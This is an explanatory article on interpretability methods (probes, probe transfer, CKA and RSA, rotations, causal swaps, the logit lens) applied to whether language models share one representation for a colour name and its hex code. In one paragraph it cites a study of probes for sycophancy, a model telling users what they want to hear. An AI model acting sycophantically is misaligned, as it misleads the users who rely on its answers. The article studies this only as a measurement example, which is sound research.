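# Do language models represent a colour name and its hex code as the same concept?

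## Colour notations and how a language model reads them

A web designer who wants a dark orange button can write the colour as "dark orange", #FF8C00 or rgb(255, 140, 0). All three notations, or ways of writing something down, produce the same colour on the screen. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, meet all of these notations in their training text, and a capable model can usually convert one into another. A model that can do this may still represent the colour differently inside depending on the notation, or it may reach the same representation by different routes.

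Screens make colours by mixing red, green and blue light, so an RGB colour is a set of three intensities, or channels, each running from 0 to 255. The rgb() notation gives them as decimal numbers. A hex code gives the same numbers in base 16, with two digits for each channel and the letters A to F standing for 10 to 15. In #FF8C00, FF is 15 × 16 + 15 = 255 for red, 8C is 8 × 16 + 12 = 140 for green, and 00 is 0 for blue. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the standards for web pages, lists the same hex code and decimal values for the keyword "darkorange" in its *CSS Color Module Level 4*.

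The order of the pairs matters as much as their values. The code #008CFF, a clear blue, contains the same three pairs as dark orange (#FF8C00) in reverse order. A model that encoded which pairs occur in a code but not their positions could not distinguish the two colours.

Hue is the property that separates the two colours most plainly. It is a position on a circle that starts at red (0 degrees) and passes through green (120) and blue (240) on its way back to red. When red is the strongest channel, the formula is

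hue = 60 × (green − blue) / (largest channel − smallest channel)

which for dark orange gives 60 × 140/255, or about 33 degrees, a little over a quarter of the way from red to green. When blue is the strongest channel, the count starts from 240 and the numerator becomes red minus green, so #008CFF comes out at 240 − 33 = 207 degrees, almost on the opposite side of the circle. No single channel contains the hue. A green value of 140 pulls the colour from red towards yellow in one code and from blue towards cyan in the other.

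Equal steps in hue do not look equal, however. In W3C's example, hues 220 and 250 are two fairly similar blues, while hues 50 and 80, also 30 degrees apart, look very different. The International Commission on Illumination introduced the colour space CIELAB in 1976 to deal with this kind of mismatch. CIELAB has one axis for lightness, one from green to purplish red and one from blue to yellow, and the distance between two points roughly matches how different the two colours look to people. Its known faults include a bend in the blue region, where a strong blue turns purplish as it fades, and a tendency to overstate differences between vivid colours. Researchers still usually use CIELAB to test whether a model arranges colours the way people see them.

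A colour name is less precise than a hex code. Web browsers assign "darkorange" one exact colour, but in ordinary English "dark orange" covers a range of shades. The official web names are also inconsistent with each other, since "darkgray" is lighter than "gray". Even a model with a single representation of colour should therefore show some mismatch between a name and its code, so a small mismatch is weak evidence for or against a single representation.

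### How a tokenizer cuts up a colour code

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The common method for choosing tokens is byte-pair encoding, which learns them from how often they occur, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. It therefore tends to keep common English words whole and split rare strings into several tokens.

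Many tokenizers first apply a fixed rule that cuts the text into pieces, and the byte-pair step then works inside each piece without ever joining two of them. Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, take apart a widely used rule called cl100k. In simplified form, it keeps a run of letters together with one character in front of it, such as a space or a #, and it collects digits in groups of up to three. According to the source code of docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party version of OpenAI's tokenizer, GPT-4 and Llama 3 both use this rule, while Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 use a variant that takes digits one at a time. Working through the two rules by hand gives these pieces:

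| Colour | Code | GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark orange | #FF8C00 | #FF · 8 · C · 00 | #FF · 8 · C · 0 · 0 |
| Blue | #008CFF | # · 008 · CFF | # · 0 · 0 · 8 · CFF |
| Reddish orange | #FF5733 | #FF · 573 · 3 | #FF · 5 · 7 · 3 · 3 |
| Purple | #800080 | # · 800 · 080 | # · 8 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 8 · 0 |

The pieces do not match the colour channels. In dark orange, no piece crosses a channel boundary, but the green value is split into 8 and C. In the blue, under the GPT-4 rule, 008 holds all of red and half of green, and CFF holds the other half of green and all of blue. Any code without letters, like the purple one, splits in the middle of the green pair. The splits depend on where letters appear in the code, which has nothing to do with the colour.

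These are the largest possible pieces, and byte-pair encoding may split them further. The split also depends on context. After a space or a quotation mark, the # joins that character and leaves FF on its own. Tokenizers also treat "ff" and "FF" as different strings, even though #ff8c00 and #FF8C00 are the same colour in a browser.

Butt, Hernández and colleagues (2026) report in *NumColor* that the tokenizers of image generators show the same irregularity. One tokenizer may split #FF5733 into #, FF, 57 and 33, which keeps the colour channels separate, and another into #FF and 5733, which merges green and blue. Butt and colleagues partly blame this fragmentation for image generators' trouble with colour codes. FLUX, for instance, produced a colour in the right category only 13.8 percent of the time, when there were 13 broad categories and chance would give 7.7 percent. They also blame the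 rarity of colour codes in image captions. Language models train on a great deal of web code, so this failure may not carry over to them.

The rgb() notation contains the same information as the hex code but is split more cleanly. Its numbers never have more than three digits, so the GPT-4 rule puts 255, 140 and 0 each in its own piece.

Some engineers avoid the problem by giving each colour a single token. *RefineSVG* (2026) describes a model that turns pictures into vector graphics code and has 256 such tokens in its vocabulary. Each token's vector starts as the average of the vectors for a short description in words, which builds in a link between colour and language. An ordinary language model has to learn any such link during training.

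Splitting the hex code into several tokens does not by itself prevent this. GPT models can process "tiktoken" as three tokens, and they could process #FF8C00 as four. But the way the code is split determines how much computation remains. No token of the hex code contains the number 140, so any later stage that uses it has to combine the 8 and the C, with the 8 multiplied by 16.

### Layers, features and probes

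That later work happens in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer does two things. Its attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer does not overwrite the vector; it adds its output to what is already there:

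new vector = old vector + output of the layer

The running total for each token is called the residual stream. It starts as little more than the token's identity, and successive layers add information from the context.

In chatbots, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at #FF in #FF8C00 therefore cannot reflect the green and blue values, which come later. The whole code is first available at the final 00. If the model forms a representation of dark orange from the code, it can do so only at that token or a later one, after enough layers of processing.

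A feature is a property that the model represents, often as a direction in the residual stream. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal vectors into many features, few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists one from layer 7 of the small model GPT-2 with the automatic label "color names and their descriptions". It lists another from GPT-2's attention layers with the label "hexadecimal color codes and related data structures", but shows no example text that activates it, so the label deserves little trust. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it lists a feature that makes the words "saturation", "Hue" and "Hex" more likely to come next.

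Judging by their labels, the two GPT-2 features mark the kind of text, and neither distinguishes orange from blue. They therefore don't show that the model represents names and codes separately. A model can have one direction for "this is a hex code" and another for the colour itself, and every notation could share the second.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property chosen in advance from a network's internal vectors. A linear probe for the red channel multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the sum is close to the true red value. Hue is an angle, so hues of 359 and 1 degrees are neighbours, but a probe that predicts a single number would treat them as far apart. Predicting the sine and cosine of the hue avoids this problem. A successful probe shows that the information is present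 in the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

### Two questions and three answers

These terms let us separate two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the model represents a colour along the same directions in its internal vectors when the notation changes, for example from "dark orange" to #FF8C00. The full vectors can still differ, because they also encode the surrounding text and the notation, which the model needs to continue a line of code correctly. The second is whether the model represents a code as one colour or as three channel values.

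Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. The codes #FF8C00 and rgb(255, 140, 0) could lead to the same vectors even if those vectors encoded only the numbers 255, 140 and 0, and not the colour orange. Conversely, a model could represent #FF8C00 as a single colour, including its hue, in directions that it does not use when it processes the colour's name.

A model's answers alone are weak evidence of whether it represents a colour name and its hex code as the same concept. In *ColorGPT*, Xia, Inoue and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to fill in one missing colour in a design, and varied only the notation and the conversions it required. GPT-4o was right 52.6 percent of the time with hex codes, 42.9 percent with RGB values, 38.8 percent with CIELAB values and 17.1 percent with words. The score for words is low partly because Xia and colleagues had to use a dictionary to translate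 each word back into an exact colour. When the task was composing a palette from a description, words gave slightly better results than hex codes. Scoring is less likely to explain the gap between hex codes and RGB values, because the conversion between them is exact. But that gap could arise when the model processes the input, chooses a colour or writes the result, and only a gap from the last two steps would be compatible with a common representation of the colours it was given.

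Three answers are in play:

- **Shared representation:** both notations use the same directions for the same content, so the name and the code of dark orange arrive at the same place.
- **Channel-by-channel representation:** the model stores the parts of a code separately and combines them only when a task needs it, much as Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models store numbers digit by digit.
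- **Matched representations:** each notation has its own directions, but a simple map such as a rotation carries one set onto the other, so orange lies between red and yellow in both.

A probe's success on hex codes is compatible with all of these possibilities. To distinguish them, researchers have to test across notations, for example by applying a probe trained on colour names to hex codes, or by swapping internal vectors between name and code inputs and observing the output.

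Colour suits this kind of test because the true relations between colours are known. Anyone can compute the hue of #FF8C00 or its CIELAB distance from #008CFF, whereas nobody can say exactly how far apart "sofa" and "couch" should be. The notations also have almost no characters in common. "Dark orange" and #FF8C00 share none, and #FF8C00 and rgb(255, 140, 0) share only the zero. Shared spelling therefore can't explain similar vectors for a colour name and its code, as it might for English "colour" and French "couleur", which have most of their letters in common.

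A model could still have learned to match colour names with hex codes by rote, because the web standard has fewer than 150 names and tables that pair them with codes, such as "darkorange" with #FF8C00, are common online. But there are 256 × 256 × 256 hex codes, about 16.8 million, and nearly all of them, including #008CFF, have no standard name. A model that places those correctly must be getting the colour from the digits.

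## How to test whether two notations share a representation

All the tests start with the same two vectors for each colour, x for its name and y for its hex code. To get them, a researcher runs the model on the same sentence twice, once with the name and once with the code, and records the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name or code in one chosen layer.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but an invented model with only four is enough to show what each test measures. In this model the vectors for names lie on a circle in dimensions 1 and 2, and the vectors for hex codes lie on an identical circle in dimensions 3 and 4. Here are four colours roughly a quarter of the hue circle apart:

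| Colour | Hex code | Hue (rounded) | Name vector x | Code vector y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | #FF0000 | 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Chartreuse | #7FFF00 | 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cyan | #00FFFF | 180° | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Blue violet | #8A2BE2 | 270° | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |

On each circle, the first number is the cosine of the hue and the second is the sine.

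### A separate probe for each notation

The simplest test is to train one probe on names and another on codes. A linear probe computes

prediction = w · h + b

where h is the internal vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Hue needs two such sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The researcher then scores the predictions on colours that were not in the training set, often with

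R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time. In the invented model, both probes score 1, because the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) give the hue of every name, and the weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) give the hue of every code.

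If one probe recovers hue from colour names and another recovers it from hex codes, then a linear formula exists for each notation, but the same formula may not work for both. Comparing the two probes' weights doesn't show whether it does, because with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred colours, many different sets of weights fit equally well.

A powerful probe may also be doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to find each word's part of speech in the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word a random label, trained the same kinds of probe on those labels and compared the results:

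selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe predicted 97.2 percent of the parts of speech and 71.2 percent of the random labels correctly, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the second probe could learn almost any labelling, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

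The same control works for continuous values such as a colour channel. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, retrains the probe and reports 1 − (probe error / control error). A researcher can also shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether swapping in a given internal vector will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the model's reasoning the vector comes from, so a probe could score well from position alone. To rule this out, the paper shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls. For colours, a researcher could shuffle hues only among codes that begin with the same two digits, since an initial FF makes a warm colour more likely.

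Random labels are an imperfect baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74.48 percent on them, and questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible. The model's internal vectors identify the word, so a label tied to the word may be readable from those vectors.

Random labels also don't reveal when a probe is calculating the answer instead of memorising it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, ran into this problem when they trained small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers and probed the vector at the equals sign for each digit of the result. In the models that wrote the result one digit at a time, starting with the units, linear probes found the units digit but stayed near chance on the tens and hundreds. A nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer of 64 units, scored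 above chance on the tens and hundreds in the two middle layers of one type of model, but not in the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that this probe was partly solving the addition itself.

That is the most likely reading, but a model that computed the later digits in some nonlinear form and then discarded them would produce the same probe results. Nonlinear probes are not always misleading. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models that wrote the whole result as one token really did store the units digit nonlinearly, because the nonlinear probe found it much more easily. A probe designed to find digits arranged on a circle failed on the models that both read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, although these models solved about 85 percent of the sums. Similarly, a probe that predicts the sine and cosine of hue could miss a hue stored in another shape.

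With hex codes, even a linear probe can do part of the calculation. Take these two sums:

red − (green + blue) / 2  and  0.866 × (green − blue)

Two weighted sums of the red, green and blue values, R − (G + B)/2 and (√3/2)(G − B), place a colour on a plane where its angle approximates its hue. For dark orange (#FF8C00) the sums are 185 and 121, which give an angle of 33 degrees, the same hue as the exact formula. A linear probe can therefore recover hue fairly well from vectors that contain only the three channel values. The control is to train the same probe on the channel values alone. The model's internal vectors are evidence of a combined colour only if the probe scores better on them than on the channel values.

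### Probe transfer

Probe transfer applies the probe trained on names to the codes without retraining it:

prediction for a code = w(names) · y + b(names)

In the invented model, dimensions 3 and 4 are zero for every name, so ordinary training leaves the probes' weights on them at zero. For red's code, the cosine probe then gives (1, 0, 0, 0) · (0, 0, 1, 0) = 0, and the sine probe also gives 0. The same happens for the other three codes, so the prediction is always the centre of the circle, which has no hue, and R² falls from 1 to 0.

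*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives a general rule for how well probes transfer in simple networks, using a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. The more closely the directions for shape align in the two contexts, the better the probe transfers. It transfers completely if the directions coincide, detects nothing if they are at right angles, and gives reversed answers if they are opposite. A probe that transfers from one notation to the other is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared representation than two separate probes that each work on one notation.

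Failed transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose the model represented hex codes on the same circle as names, but also added a constant (3, 2) to every hex code's representation in dimensions 1 and 2. Red would move to (4, 2), chartreuse to (3, 3), cyan to (2, 2) and blue violet to (3, 1). The name probe would decode these as hues of 27, 45, 45 and 18 degrees, all between red and yellow. The test would fail badly even though both notations used the same directions for hue.

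This happens in real models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) trains a probe for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on prompts that assign a persona. On prompts without a persona, the probe performed at chance in every layer, because the persona had shifted all the vectors by about the same amount. Standardising each set of vectors with its own mean and spread raised transfer well above chance, with a peak at layer 22.

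The control for colours subtracts the mean name vector from each name's vector and the mean code vector from each code's vector before testing. Both sets must contain the same colours, because if the names were mostly warm and the codes mostly cool, subtracting the means would remove part of the colour difference along with the offset between names and codes.

Centring corrects only a constant shift. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), a probe for the answer a model was about to give worked when trained on several prompt formats together. When one format was left out of training, the correlation on that format was only about 0.38 to 0.44, and adjusting for mean and scale did not restore it. The information was probably present in every format but lay along different directions. In the invented colour model, a probe with weights (1, 0, 1, 0) would likewise read the cosine of both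 names and codes. A probe trained on both notations together can succeed without any shared direction, so a transfer test is still needed.

### Geometry match

A geometry match compares the arrangement of the colours within each notation and ignores where in the internal space that arrangement lies. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of colours in one notation, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists:

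RSA = correlation of |x(i) − x(j)| with |y(i) − y(j)| over all pairs of colours i and j

In the invented model, neighbouring colours are √2 apart and opposite colours are 2 apart, both for names and for codes. The two lists of distances are therefore identical, and their correlation is 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the other common measure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Its linear form is

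CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are tables with one centred vector per row, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 0 means no similarity and 1 means the same arrangement. For the four colours, the score is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

CKA and RSA can both give a perfect score to two notations whose representations have no dimension in common. Kornblith and colleagues show that the CKA score does not change when one set of vectors is rotated or uniformly scaled, and the same is true of RSA with Euclidean distances. This is useful for comparing two networks, whose dimensions have no common order, but it means that matching geometry cannot show whether two notations share one representation or have separate representations with the same structure.

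The next step is to look for the rotation. A standard method, the orthogonal Procrustes solution, multiplies each centred code vector by the matching name vector, adds up the results in a matrix and splits it:

sum of y xᵀ = U S Vᵀ, and then Q = U Vᵀ

Q is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the names as close as possible to the codes. In the invented model, it maps dimension 1 to dimension 3 and dimension 2 to dimension 4. The name probe's weights therefore change from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), and the probe with these new weights reads every code correctly. Because the probe transfers only with the rotation, this is a case of matched representations.

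Restricting the map to rotations matters because, with about 140 colour names and vectors of 4,096 entries, some unrestricted linear map will usually carry the names exactly onto the codes, even if the researcher pairs them at random. A rotation cannot stretch the space, so it is harder to fit to random pairs, but it can still overfit. The researcher should therefore fit the rotation on some colours and test the carried-over probe on others. Measuring how closely the two sets fit is not enough. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which moves probes between models, states in its subtitle that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer.

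### Doubts about CKA

CKA can be high for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard version rises towards 1 as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of examples. For two random sets of n vectors with d dimensions each, the approximation they cite reduces to

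CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 140 colours in 4,096 dimensions, standard CKA can give a score of about 0.97 (4,096 / 4,237) even when names and codes are unrelated. Real internal vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation would usually be milder, but a raw score of 0.9 on a list of colour names could still mean very little. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, standard CKA gave the same scores whether or not they shuffled which recording belonged to which image. A debiased version of CKA correctly gave zero for the shuffled data.

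Searching through layers raises the score further. A model with 32 layers offers 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways to pair a layer for names with a layer for codes, and the best of 1,024 chance results can look impressive. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a control for both problems. The researcher shuffles the pairing of names and codes K times, repeats the whole search each time, and computes

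p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

The four-colour example fails this control. Four names can be paired with four codes in 24 ways, and 8 of these only turn or flip the square, which leaves every distance unchanged. A third of all shuffles would therefore score a perfect 1 on RSA. Evidence of a geometry match requires many colours at uneven distances, so four evenly spaced colours can only illustrate one.

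Gröger and colleagues applied their control to the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. The trend in CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best score over all layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, the corrected trend kept its sign. A study of colours can guard against this problem by choosing the layer before looking at the scores, or by choosing it on one set of colours and testing it on another.

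CKA can also be too low. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving a single vector far enough away can make the score collapse, even if the two sets are otherwise identical. Shifting a whole group of vectors can have the same effect, even when the same linear classifier still works. Hex codes could easily produce such a shift, because tokenizers split codes with letters differently from codes without them. If the split moved one group of vectors in a direction unrelated to hue, CKA would drop but a hue probe would still work as well as before. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have much higher or lower CKA scores while barely changing the networks' behaviour. A CKA score therefore needs support from a test that involves the colour itself, such as probe transfer with and without the rotation.

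### The causal swap

These tests don't show whether the model uses the information they find. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of simple objects in eight colours and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85. A probe on only the model's final scores for "yes" and "no" had an accuracy of 0.14, barely above the chance level of 0.12. The answer needed one bit of information, but the internal vectors held much more, including the objects' material and size when the question had mentioned neither.

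However, Fedzechkina and colleagues could still recover the colour at the output, with an accuracy of 0.84, from the scores of about 35 candidate words, most of which the model would hardly ever have chosen. A small change in the scores of unlikely words is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a piece of information, and a change in its answer is better evidence.

A causal swap measures this directly. Suppose that one prompt is about #008CFF and the model answers "blue", while the same prompt about "dark orange" leads to "orange". Let s be the score of "orange" minus the score of "blue". The researcher runs the #008CFF prompt again, replaces the vector at the last token of the code with the one recorded for "dark orange", and lets the remaining layers finish:

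effect = (s after the swap − s for the code) / (s for the name − s for the code)

An effect of 0 means the swap made no difference, and an effect of 1 means the model responded as if the prompt had contained the name.

Replacing a vector in the hex code with one from a colour name may have only a weak effect because later tokens can still draw on the code's earlier tokens, whose vectors are unchanged. The effect should therefore be compared with that of swapping in a vector from another hex code at the same layer. Two further controls are swapping in a vector from the same colour's name, which should leave the answer unchanged, and adding a random vector of the same length, which shows how much an arbitrary disturbance affects the answer.

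A strong effect does not prove a shared representation either. In the invented model, replacing the vector for cyan's code with the vector for the name "red" also replaces the code's circle with the name's. Later layers used to answer questions about colour names will then read "red" from dimensions 1 and 2, so the swap succeeds even though the two notations share no representation.

A narrower version changes only the colour, by adding the difference between two names to a code. From cyan to red, the names differ by (2, 0, 0, 0). If both notations used dimensions 1 and 2, adding this to the code for cyan would give exactly the code for red. In the invented model it gives (2, 0, −1, 0), which still has cyan on the circle used for codes. After the rotation, the difference becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), and adding it gives (0, 0, 1, 0), the code for red. Any constant offset between the notations cancels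 in the subtraction, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows for changes carried from one model to another. If later layers add the two circles together, the unrotated change could also alter the answer, so the result needs to be read together with probe transfer.

The three answers then predict different results:

| Test | Shared representation | Matched representations | Channel-by-channel representation |
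|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probes | Find hue in both notations | Find hue in both notations | Find the channels in codes, and hue as far as linear sums give it |
| Probe transfer after centring | Works | Works only with a rotation | Fails for hue, unless the model also stores names as channel values |
| Geometry match | High | High | Partial, because distances between codes follow the RGB values |
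| Adding a difference between two names to a code | Changes the answer | Changes it reliably only after a rotation | Has little effect |

A channel-by-channel representation can also be tested by changing one channel at a time. For example, using the direction found by a green probe to lower dark orange's green value from 140 to 0 should change the model's answer from orange to red and leave the red and blue values unchanged.

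### Same word, same web page, same digits

A colour name and its hex code can produce similar vectors for reasons that have little to do with colour. For example, if both prompts end just before the model writes "orange", their vectors in late layers may be similar because both encode the upcoming word. Models that Baeumel and colleagues trained to add numbers show how closely internal vectors can follow the output. Linear probes found only the next digit when a model wrote one digit at a time, but all three digits when it wrote the whole number at once.

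The control separates the colour from the word the model outputs. A prompt can ask whether a colour is warm, so that red and dark orange both lead to "yes", or ask for the opposite colour, so that dark orange leads to "blue". If the representations of names and hex codes still match by colour under these prompts, the output word does not explain the match. Researchers have run a similar check on arithmetic.

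A probe trained on colour names may also work on hex codes because the model has memorised listed pairs such as "darkorange" and #FF8C00. The model could look up the name from the code and then process the name, so the representation would be shared only for listed codes. Testing codes that have no standard name controls for this. For example, #FD8E03 is almost the same orange as #FF8C00, so if the probe works well on #FF8C00 but badly on #FD8E03, the model has probably memorised the pair. The test set should also exclude every colour in the probe's training set, in either notation, because otherwise the probe can memorise too.

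Spelling alone can also produce a match in geometry. Codes that begin with the same digits often have similar colours, so vectors that reflect only the spelling will partly follow the colour circle. A test can separate the two by using codes with similar spellings but different colours, or the reverse. #FF8C00 and #0F8C00 differ in one character, but the first is orange and the second is green. #7F7F7F and #808080 differ in all six characters but are nearly identical greys. A model that represents the colour should place the two greys close together and the orange and green far apart.

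## The case for one shared representation

A language model could process each kind of input separately, or it could convert every kind into a common form, work in that form and convert the result back. A common form saves capacity because the model has to learn each fact and operation only once. If "dark orange" and #FF8C00 led to the same internal representation, anything the model learned about the name, such as that the colour is warm, would also apply to the code.

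The more forms a concept has, the more output mechanisms a model saves by sharing one representation across them. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) reason that a model with language-independent concepts needs one output mechanism per language, while a model that ties each concept to a language needs one for every pair of different input and output languages. For ten languages, the first model needs 10 mechanisms and the second needs 90.

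Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, call the common form a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience about a central region that combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses. In a language model, the early layers would convert the input into the hub, the middle layers would compute there, and the last layers would turn the result into output tokens. The hypothesis predicts that

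similarity(M(a), M(b)) > similarity(M(a), M(c))

Here M(a) is the internal vector for an input a, such as an English sentence. The input b has the same content in another form, such as a Chinese translation, and c is an unrelated input in that other form. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Unlike RSA and CKA, this test is sensitive to rotation. In the invented four-dimensional model, the vector for the name "red" has a cosine of 0 with every code, including red's, so representations that match except for a rotation would fail. A small common part is enough to give the right pair a higher cosine than the wrong ones, so a pass doesn't mean that the two forms share everything.

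Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mix. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation rose above 0.8. Unrelated sentences also scored high, so much of that similarity is not due to shared meaning. Translations scored higher than unrelated sentences by less than 0.3, but this gap appeared in all four models and was largest in the middle layers, as the hypothesis predicts.

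### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

A model ends its computation by comparing the last layer's vector with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary:

probabilities = softmax(O · h)

The rows of O are the stored token vectors, h is the internal vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer. It needs no training and shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

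*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama-2 while it translated single words. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word only in the last ones. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language dominated up to layer 40, English dominated from 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated after that.

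Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. When Llama-3 processed Chinese sentences, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31, almost the end of the model. In Baichuan-2, Chinese tokens appeared in the middle layers even for English text. BLOOM had no clear middle language, and its nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

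### A common concept or just English?

These English words are the most striking evidence for a hub, but also the easiest to dispute. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes two readings. The model may translate its input into English and reason there, or it may work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Under the first reading, the hub is English itself, and the lens has found a translation step rather than the shared concept the hypothesis predicts.

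The findings of Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, come close to the first reading. Models processing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin first formed representations close to English for words with substantial meaning. Steering (adding a vector to the internal state to change the output) also worked better with vectors computed from English than with vectors computed from the language of the text.

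Wendler and colleagues defend the second reading. The lens can return only tokens, so it gives the nearest word even for a vector that represents no word. In the middle layers of the largest Llama-2, the vectors lined up only weakly with the token vectors, at about 20 percent of the level for a typical token. The figure rose to 30 percent when Chinese words replaced English ones in the lens's output. Most of the vector therefore held information that the lens does not show. English made up 89.7 percent of the training text, which could explain why English words lie nearest.

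Some of the English signal may not reflect concepts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied the lens to a model with English prompts and Norwegian Nynorsk, Russian or Chinese as the target language. With Nynorsk as the target, the probability of English function words, the grammatical words of a sentence, rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03. With Russian or Chinese as the target, the probability of Cyrillic or Chinese characters did not rise until layer 24. Function words carry little meaning, so their rise looks like a default output language that later layers override. This weakens the lens evidence for a hub as much as it weakens the lens evidence for translation into English.

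The intermediate language also varies with the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers of one model adapted to Japanese, but cautions that the lens gives suggestive rather than causal evidence. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model was given English recordings, and the top words in its middle layers were 52.6 percent English and 38.5 percent Chinese. For one music clip, the word for music appeared in five languages at once, which a plain translation into English would not produce.

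Causal swaps provide better evidence. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. With swaps up to layer 11, the output was still "lemon" in Chinese. Swaps at layers 12 to 16 produced "lemon" in Italian, and later swaps produced "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept therefore enter the vector at different depths, and a swap can change the language without changing the concept.

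They then averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average in place of the French word. If each vector is a sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

mean vector = concept + mean of the five language parts

and the concept survives. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should be a muddle. In fact the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese more reliably than a concept from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages brought no such gain. The result held in several other models, and Llama-2 could even write a definition of the averaged concept.

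This rules out concepts tied to the input language, but the model could still be translating into English. If it had already turned all five words into the English "book", their average would still be "book". Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this more directly by training models on different mixtures of languages. The models trained without English developed the same kind of shared space, with language-specific processing in the later layers. A shared space therefore does not depend on English, although it may still be skewed towards English in models trained mostly on English.

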